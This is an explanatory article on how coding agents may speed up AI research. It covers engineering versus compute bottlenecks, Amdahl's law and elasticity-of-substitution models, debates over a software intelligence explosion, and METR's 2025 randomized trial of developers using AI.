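# Automated software engineering and the pace of AI research: training systems, engineering bottlenecks and niche software

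## How faster programming could speed up AI research

Automated software engineering is the use of AI systems to write, test and repair computer programs. Since about 2025, its main tool has been the coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs, tests and corrects code over many steps with little human input. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, build these agents and also use them heavily in their own work. Much of AI research is programming, so a lab that programs faster may improve its models faster, and better models write better code. In the extreme case, AI systems would design and build their own more capable successors, which would then do the same. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

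Researchers disagree about how much a lab would gain from faster programming. Some think labs are short of engineering capacity, while others think they are short of things that faster coding does not supply, especially computing power and good judgment about what to try.

### The work of building a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training means repeatedly giving it text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting the numbers slightly. The basic procedure fits on a page or two of code, but running it on thousands of chips for weeks takes far more code.

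Somebody first has to prepare the data by collecting text and code, removing duplicates and junk, and converting the rest into a form that the chips can read quickly. Labs also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results, so data preparation now includes building these practice environments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, mentions a lab employee who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have made himself.

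The training framework is the software that spreads the training of one model over many chips, moves data between them and recovers from failures. It relies on kernels, small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If a lab's kernels run at half the possible speed, the lab needs about twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

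Researchers also need tools that launch experiments with different settings, and databases that store the results so that they can compare new runs with earlier ones. They have to monitor large runs, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes as tricky because it depends on rules of thumb and on interventions made during the run. They then evaluate the trained model by testing what it can do and where it fails. Before any of this, someone has to choose which data mixtures, designs and training methods get a share of the lab's research compute, which is the computing power it spends on experiments and training rather than on serving customers.

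Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), broadly divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research includes deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers from research scientists in nearly the same way, and they include dividing compute among projects in the scientists' job.

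Researchers draw the line between research and engineering in different places. Chan and colleagues count writing and debugging code as part of designing an experiment, whereas Toner and colleagues treat design as scientists' work and coding as engineers' work. An agent that writes the code for an experiment therefore automates part of experimental design under the first scheme and engineering under the second. Two people can disagree about how much research AI systems do simply because they classify coding differently.

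### A coding agent at work

A coding agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with a program that acts on that text. When the model writes a command, such as one to open a file, replace certain lines or run a test, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output from the updated input. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a closing report instead of another command.

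Suppose a training run becomes unstable every few days and a researcher suspects one layer of the model. In two or three sentences, she asks a coding agent for a tool that logs the size of the corrections each training step computes for every layer. The agent searches the codebase for the training loop and finds the line where the corrections become available. It writes a function that computes their size, inserts a call to it, and starts a short test on a small model spread over four chips.

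The test finishes without an error, but the logged values do not match those from a second test on a single chip. Each of the four chips holds only a quarter of each layer, and the function has measured the quarters separately. The agent rewrites the function so that the chips add up their squared values before taking the square root, then runs both tests again, and the values match. It then times the run and finds that the logging slows down every step. It changes the function to log only every hundredth step and submits the change with a short description. A colleague or another AI system reviews the change, and once it passes and enters the company's shared codebase, it counts as merged code.

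A human programmer would go through much the same steps. The researcher still had to form the suspicion about the layer, and she will have to interpret the graphs.

Anthropic describes a similar real case. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example to show what its product can do, so it is weak evidence about the average task.

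Coding agents grew out of code completion, which offered programmers the next few lines as they typed. Chatbots came next, and people copied snippets from them into their editors. In 2025, agents began to edit whole files on their own, and current ones also run code and hand hours of work to other agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It rated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, at 16 hours or more. METR (2026) has also warned that this "time horizon" is not how long an AI system can work independently.

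### From faster code to better models

For any of this to produce better models sooner, four things have to happen in turn:

1. People and agents write code faster.
2. Working software arrives sooner, with testing, review and repair included.
3. Researchers use the software to run more experiments, or better ones.
4. Models improve faster as a result.

A gain at any step can disappear at the next, as the logging tool example shows with invented numbers. Without AI, the job takes eight working days: two for the researcher to write and test the tool, half a day for a colleague to review it, five for the diagnostic run, and half a day to read the results. If an agent cuts the two days of coding to two hours, coding is eight times faster, but the whole job takes six and a quarter days, which is 1.28 times faster. If everyone in the company produces code at the new rate and the review queue grows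 by a day, the overall speedup falls to 1.1 times. If the suspect layer turns out to be harmless, the researcher has ruled out one possible cause but has not yet improved the model.

This somewhat understates how much the agent helps. The researcher can use her nearly two free days to start a second experiment, if the lab has chips to run it on. Some code also gets more work out of the existing chips. A faster kernel does this directly, and a logging tool that shows on the first day that a run will fail frees four days of computing for other work.

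Whether there are chips for the second experiment is a question about bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the pace of the whole, so that more of the other inputs adds little. To find it, one would increase each input in turn while holding the rest fixed. If a lab's chips are all busy, then doubling the speed of its programmers adds few experiments and doubling its chips adds many, and compute is the bottleneck. If chips stand idle while researchers wait for working code, engineering is. (Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, puts the idea in its simplest formal version: the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole.)

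The bottleneck in a process therefore changes over time, because relieving one step leaves another as the limit. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck since agents began producing so much code. Bottlenecks also vary in severity, because one input can partly substitute for another. For example, a lab short of chips can have its researchers think harder about which runs to launch.

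Toner and colleagues suggest that the lasting bottleneck in AI research could be compute or the tasks that AI systems may keep failing at, especially messy ones with vague goals and no clear measure of success. Anthropic responds to the worry about judgment by arguing that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, progress mostly means scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at.

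Although most of the work is repair, the remaining work could still slow research down, and it is unclear how much. Anthropic itself reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Scaling something up also requires chips, no matter how quickly an agent fixes what breaks.

The workshop participants could not settle the question either. Those who expected fast progress tended to attribute each remaining obstacle to missing software tools. Participants who expected slow progress could reply that the tasks already automated were unusually easy to specify and check, so quick progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Because each side could explain evidence that seemed to favour the other, it makes sense to examine each step from faster programming to faster AI research separately.

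### Code share, uplift and research acceleration

Even if AI writes most of the code at a lab, the lab's engineers may not be several times more productive, and even if they are, its research may not go several times faster. People often conflate these three claims, which concern different stages of the work.

Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, but this code share doesn't measure how much faster its engineers work. An engineer who has an agent write all her code, and then spends as long correcting it as she would have spent writing it, has a code share of 100% and has saved no time. Measures of AI's share in research as a whole don't measure speed either. Anthropic proposed one in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), and Mint reported the first result in *AI's role in building AI surging?*: Claude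 "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

Uplift is how many times as much a person or team produces with AI as without it, so an uplift figure means little unless the kind of output is specified. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on how people switch between tasks. An engineer works eight hours a day, and each document or code change takes her an hour to write. Without AI, she writes four of each. When AI halves the time for a code change, she chooses to write four documents and eight code changes.

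Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, and where depends on how well extra code makes up for the documents she did not write. If AI cuts each code change from five hours to one, the range widens to between 67% and 200%. So a person can report a very large uplift on her current tasks and still be only modestly more useful. The ordering also assumes that she knows how much AI speeds up each task and divides her time accordingly, which real people may not do.

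Survey answers show a similar gap. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, the median answers were that they worked three times as fast and produced between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

Research acceleration, the last step in the chain, is how many times faster models improve now than they did over a stated earlier period. Uplift compares a team using AI with the same team at the same moment without it, while acceleration compares the present with a past when the team may have had fewer people, fewer chips and some AI help already. A lab could therefore show acceleration for reasons unrelated to coding agents.

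Figures from Anthropic show how much larger self-reported productivity gains can be than the acceleration in AI progress. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, summarised an investigation that METR published in November 2026. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic's models, as measured by benchmark scores, were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check METR's reasoning only in part, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

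The figures of 12 and 1.9 could both be right, even if the staff's reports are accurate. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, since the rest of the process would not speed up as much.

### Programs for few users

Faster programming also makes niche software worth writing, an effect that reaches well beyond AI labs. Many useful programs for one person, one team or a small market do not exist because they would have too few users to justify a programmer's time. Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #11* gives the example of personal apps, which would never have justified the effort before coding agents made them trivial to build.

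The same thing happens inside research organisations. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, lists tools that people there have built with agents and would not have written by hand, including a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and a web page for following long agent runs. He calls such code barely useful. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the time it would once have taken.

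Faster programming also makes other kinds of work practical. According to Anthropic, Claude produced more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which in practice means nobody would have done it.

Niche software makes it harder to infer research progress from the amount of merged code. A repair to the training framework and a dashboard that its owner opens twice may have the same number of lines, but only the repair is likely to help anyone train a better model. The dashboard may still have been worth making, since it took a few minutes and only had to be useful to its owner.

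## What economic models say about engineering and compute

In the logging-tool example, an agent made the coding eight times faster and the whole job 1.28 times faster. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup for any job whose steps run in sequence. Economists have also modeled whole labs, where projects overlap and good planning can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Their results depend heavily on how much of the shortage planning can offset.

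### Amdahl's law and parallel projects

Take a project that lasts one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that goes on engineering. If engineering becomes s times faster, it takes p/s instead of p, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If engineering takes up 40% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its old time, a speedup of 1/0.64, or 1.56. Making engineering a hundred times faster raises the speedup only to 1.66. Even if engineering took no time, the project would still take 0.6 of its old time, so the speedup can't exceed 1.67.

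These figures describe how long one project takes, but a lab cares at least as much about how many projects it finishes in a month. Suppose a researcher spends four days writing code for a project, and then a training run uses 100 chips for six days without needing her attention. She can code the next project while the last one runs, so she finishes one every four days and keeps 150 chips busy on average. If an agent cuts the coding to 0.4 days, each project still takes 6.4 days, as Amdahl's law predicts, but she can launch one every 0.4 days, ten times as often as before.

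Ten times as many runs need ten times as many chips, or 1,500. If her share of the lab's research compute is 300 chips, only three runs fit at once, and she finishes a project every two days. Her output has doubled because half of her chips used to be idle, but coding even faster would not increase it further.

She can run into other limits before she runs out of chips. If each experiment builds on the result of the last, she has to wait for that result, and 1.56 is again the right figure. If she needs a full day to interpret each run, she can finish at most one project every 1.4 days, however many chips she has.

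### Trading labour against compute

The limit of three runs is rigid only because the example gives the researcher no way to manage with fewer chips. In practice she could plan more carefully and try the idea on a smaller model first. Economists describe trade-offs like this one with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

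F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the lab's effective research effort, K its research compute and L its cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other: if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and when it is above 1, they are substitutes. The exponent ρ carries the same information in a different form and is negative for complements. (At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use K^γ times L^(1−γ) instead.)

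Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each, and labour then increases tenfold. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, so F is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At σ = 1, F is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. At σ = 2, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × √10 = 2.08, and F is its square, about 4.3. The table adds two values of σ between 0.5 and 1 and a much larger increase in labour.

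| Elasticity σ | Exponent ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

In the top row, ρ = −1 and the formula is identical to Amdahl's law, with the share of time that speeds up taking the place of the weight on labour. Higher elasticities describe labs that can reorganise their work around the scarce input.

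The elasticity σ matters much more for a thousandfold increase in labour than for a modest one. Coding agents have so far produced something closer to a modest increase, because they speed up only part of researchers' work. If programming takes up half of researchers' time and becomes ten times faster, total labour grows by a factor of 1.8. Research effort then grows by a factor of 1.29 to 1.38 across the range of elasticities in the table. For such tools, the share of work that speeds up matters more than σ. Redwood Research guesses that making labour four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.65 with equal weights.

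Research effort in this sense produces better software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. Models also improve because labs train them with more compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that each source has contributed half of recent progress. If so, doubling the pace of software progress makes models improve only 1.5 times as fast.

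Engineering can increase K as well as L. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so only part of their theoretical capacity does useful work. This share is called utilisation. Raising it from 40% to 50% produces 25% more useful work, as if the lab had bought 25% more chips. With equal weights, research effort rises by 11 or 12% at every elasticity in the table. If compute is the only thing in short supply, effort rises by nearly the full 25%.

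Better engineering therefore helps even a lab whose chips are all busy, but a lab at 40% utilisation can raise it by at most a factor of 2.5. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note a similar limit for kernels, since one that runs at half its possible efficiency can at most double it. They contrast kernels with other algorithms, whose efficiency has already improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving. A large measured gain from agents on one kernel can also be a small gain for a whole training run.

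### Two estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu, two economists, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research from labs' past hiring and compute use. Their data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 comprised 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the amount of research compute and the price of renting chips.

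Over that decade compute became far cheaper relative to wages. Any lab would respond by using more compute per employee, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute can be estimated from the size of that response. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 by relating the ratio of compute to staff to the ratio of their prices. If that estimate is right, labour and compute can easily replace each other, and a lab with abundant AI labour could keep speeding up without more chips.

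They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs close in size to the lab's largest training run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The production function does not allow negative elasticities, but zero is well within the margin of error. An elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so extra labour without extra experiments would add nothing.

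A hypothetical case shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay constant while chips become ten times cheaper, and a lab responds by buying a hundred times as much research compute. Compute per employee has changed a hundredfold after a tenfold change in relative price, so the elasticity is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. Now suppose the lab's largest training run has also grown a hundredfold. Each near-frontier experiment uses a hundred times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much, and the lab can run the same number as before. The price of an experiment has changed tenfold and the number per employee has not changed, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

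The result therefore depends on how an experiment is defined, and the right definition depends on whether tests on small models reliably predict what will work in large ones. If they do, compute is the right input to count, and the lab in the example has become a hundred times better equipped. If researchers learn what they need only from runs near full size, the lab is no better equipped than before.

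Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either answer. They argue that the data behind the 2.58 estimate are better, but that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed drastically.

The −0.10 estimate has its own serious problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending to set research compute at a third of training compute for every lab in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The ratio is doubtful even for 2024, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into experiments and only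 10% into final training runs.

The 2.58 estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is just below 1, the line between complements and substitutes. With equal weights, it would still allow effort to rise to around 300 times the present level. Both economists later co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which describes their findings on this question as inconclusive.

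### The compute objection

Much of the argument about elasticities concerns a scenario well beyond today's coding agents. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over the whole of AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any additional chips. The main objection is that they would run short of compute for experiments. Tom Davidson sets it out, and then argues against it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection has five premises:

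1. Nobody can tell from theory alone which ideas will work, so progress in AI software takes compute for experiments as well as labour.
2. Labour and compute are complements. If compute stays fixed, progress has a top speed that no amount of labour can exceed.
3. The elasticity in AI research is similar to the elasticity between labour and capital elsewhere in the economy, which is about 0.7 in American manufacturing.
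4. At such elasticities the top speed is low. The manufacturing figure implies about six times the present pace, and the published estimates as a whole imply between 2 and 100 times.
5. Ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow down again even after reaching the top speed.

Davidson focuses mostly on the third premise. Economists typically estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten, a range over which nobody has tested the formula. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers of the same kind, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

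Elasticity estimates also tend to be higher when they cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory may take years or decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

He disputes the fourth premise by considering a lab with unlimited, brilliant labour. Such a lab could shrink its experiments, design them better, stop them as soon as they had served their purpose, and optimise every part of its code. He finds it implausible that this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the limit is even as low as 30-fold. From this he infers that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1.

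A lot depends on that inference, which Davidson bases on his own judgment and on conversations with AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low top speed. His reply is most convincing where he names savings that a washing-machine factory could not make, such as replacing a large experiment with a small one.

He also questions whether the scarce input would stay fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments. If an algorithm needs half as much compute to reach a given level of capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number does not rise because labs use more efficient algorithms to train bigger models.

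This disagreement separated the two estimates from the four labs. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it did not.

Some evidence points the other way. According to Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite related work that put algorithmic progress in pretraining at 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale. They add that the gap may partly reflect what labs were looking for. A lab that expects more chips next year has little reason to search for ideas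 that only help small models, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips might find more such ideas.

In the discussion under Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one reader estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight powers of ten in 13 years, and labour by three or four. The reader argued that if the two were strong complements, labour should have become the hard limit long ago, and labs should have stopped spending so much on chips. Davidson found this compelling against the simple version of the compute-bottleneck objection. He thought it was weaker against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, since their number has changed much less. Another participant replied that compute had also become vastly cheaper, so labs would have bought far more of it at almost any elasticity.

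Davidson's final estimate, which he calls very tentative, is a 10 to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite the compute objection. He defines such an explosion as a gain equivalent to having at least 100,000 times as much training compute, achieved within one year and without new hardware.

### Slow, normal and automated companies

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate the value of more and faster labour without using a production function. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three imaginary companies that have very different workforces but use the same total compute, ten million chip-years on Nvidia H100s.

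| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median at a leading lab | a leading lab after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| Chips running at once | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading lab of the near future. SlowCorp is the same lab with fewer staff, who think fifty times more slowly and are no better than today's median. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match all of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best people and fifty times as fast.

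If going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes research at least ten times as fast, the similar step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should do about the same. Greenblatt's best guess for that step is 20 times. With equal weights, the production function gives a tenfold speedup only if the elasticity is at least about 0.77, so even his lower figure of ten times conflicts with the elasticity from manufacturing.

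The argument relies on symmetry between slowing researchers down and speeding them up. Someone who thinks slower researchers would cripple a lab but faster ones would hardly help it has to explain why the gains should stop at the present human level. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and are considering what they would gain from faster researchers. They would be wrong to conclude that the gains would be small, since the faster researchers in their case are ordinary humans.

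He considers several reasons why the steps might differ. People in large teams get in each other's way more than people in small ones, so he makes AutomatedCorp's workforce fifty times larger than NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only five times smaller. Getting started also takes up a larger share of a week than of a year, so one could give SlowCorp two weeks.

A harder problem is that companies choose the amount of each input to suit the others. A wheat farmer who loses almost all his water loses most of his crop, but a hundred times the usual water would not give him a hundred times the wheat. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much here, because AI researchers' compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and additional compute has remained useful throughout.

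One reader objected that labs had years to adapt to that growth, and that their methods now suit the present ratio of labour to compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody would know how to use that many. It could not complete a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated the search for good settings. It would still be slower than a present-day lab, but nobody can say by how much.

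This objection considerably weakens the case for putting AutomatedCorp's gain at ten times or more, because part of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from the sudden change in its circumstances rather than from its lack of labour. Only the part due to labour is evidence about AutomatedCorp. AutomatedCorp could still gain a lot, because its staff would have fifty years of working time to adapt their methods.

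The comparison also assumes that the AI researchers are as good at choosing experiments as at coding them. The figure of 20 does not apply to a lab whose agents only write code faster, because the same people as at NormalCorp would still decide which experiments to run.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

A lab that becomes 1.3 or even 20 times as fast does not necessarily keep getting faster. Research has diminishing returns because people find the easy improvements first, so each further gain of the same percentage takes more work. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, in response to many reports that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. Progress will accelerate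 by itself only if better models add to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Cunningham and his eight co-authors try to measure whether this is happening. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute, stay constant. (Full automation of research is neither the same thing nor sufficient for it.) In the simplest version of their model, the condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

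- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- the response of research effort to better models;
- the response of model capabilities to more efficient algorithms.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort has also been tripling, so the return to research is 1. It measures capabilities with Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A regression of that score on training compute gives a response of about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining quantity, the proportional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

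With these values, every doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. The 4.5 points that each doubling adds must therefore at least double the research effort, or the next doubling will take longer than the last.

Nobody has directly measured how an ECI point affects research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any uplift, but more recently Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the required 15%.

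At 9%, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5, but effort would have to double to keep progress at the same pace. If one doubling took a year, the next would take roughly 16 months and the one after that nearly two years, unless the lab added people or chips.

The 9% is probably too high as an estimate of the past. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated their gain, and note that human labour is only one part of research effort. Larger self-reported gains do not obviously change the result. By the same arithmetic, even the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff later reported with an internal model reaches the threshold only if that model scores no more than about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a level Opus 4.8 has already reached.

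However, the effect of each point has probably been growing. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The figure could therefore have risen recently to well above 9%, even if its average since early 2025 is lower.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also cites a newer figure of tenfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, which covers the whole development process and not only pretraining. With that figure and all else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, below the 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

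Plausible inputs can put the threshold above or below the estimate, so the calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure than for determining whether the loop sustains itself. Two of the co-authors make a similar point in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), where they call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

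Even if the condition held today, it might not hold for long. Suppose training a model requires two processes whose compute use adds up, and agents make only one of them more efficient. The other soon accounts for nearly all the compute, and progress stalls. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of time. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Agents that are mainly good at engineering could therefore produce a burst of progress that ends when the engineering gains run out.

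More chips could prolong such a burst. Better models bring in revenue, which a lab can spend on compute for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a second feedback loop, already operating in individual companies. It could accelerate progress even where better algorithms alone would not, but it depends on how quickly others can build chips, power plants and data centres.

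Better data would improve all of these models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, though they admit this would be expensive.

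A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have to be very precise to distinguish between elasticities of substitution. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41% at 1 and by 46% at 2. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the three cases much better, but few managers have seen an increase that large.

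## Randomized trials of programmers working with AI

All of these models need a figure for how much faster people program with AI. It is hard to get one from records of ordinary work, because programmers choose AI for the tasks where they expect it to help. Suppose an engineer gives an agent her routine repairs, which would take an hour each with or without it, and writes the difficult parts of a training framework herself, which take a day each. In her records, tasks take one hour with AI and eight hours without it, although the agent has saved her no time. If an engineer instead used AI only when she was stuck, her records would understate the speedup.

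In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random which programmers use AI, or which tasks they use it on. With enough programmers or tasks, the two groups are similar on average in everything except AI use, so a large difference in speed is probably due to AI.

The first such trials studied code completion. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers wrote a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues) combined trials with 4,867 developers at three companies. Those with a completion tool finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

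Neither figure translates easily into time saved on real work. Models' training data already contains many versions of a simple web server, and the number of finished tasks can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using real tasks that developers had defined before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed. The METR researchers recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 changes to them. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

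Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. The developers recorded their screens and logged the time they spent on each task, including corrections after a colleague's review.

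The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for this. The slowdown was unexpected, and the developers did not notice it.

| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
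| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of the code,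 unreliable AI output, and the models' lack of information about unwritten conventions. They warn that the sample is too small to establish the role of any single factor.

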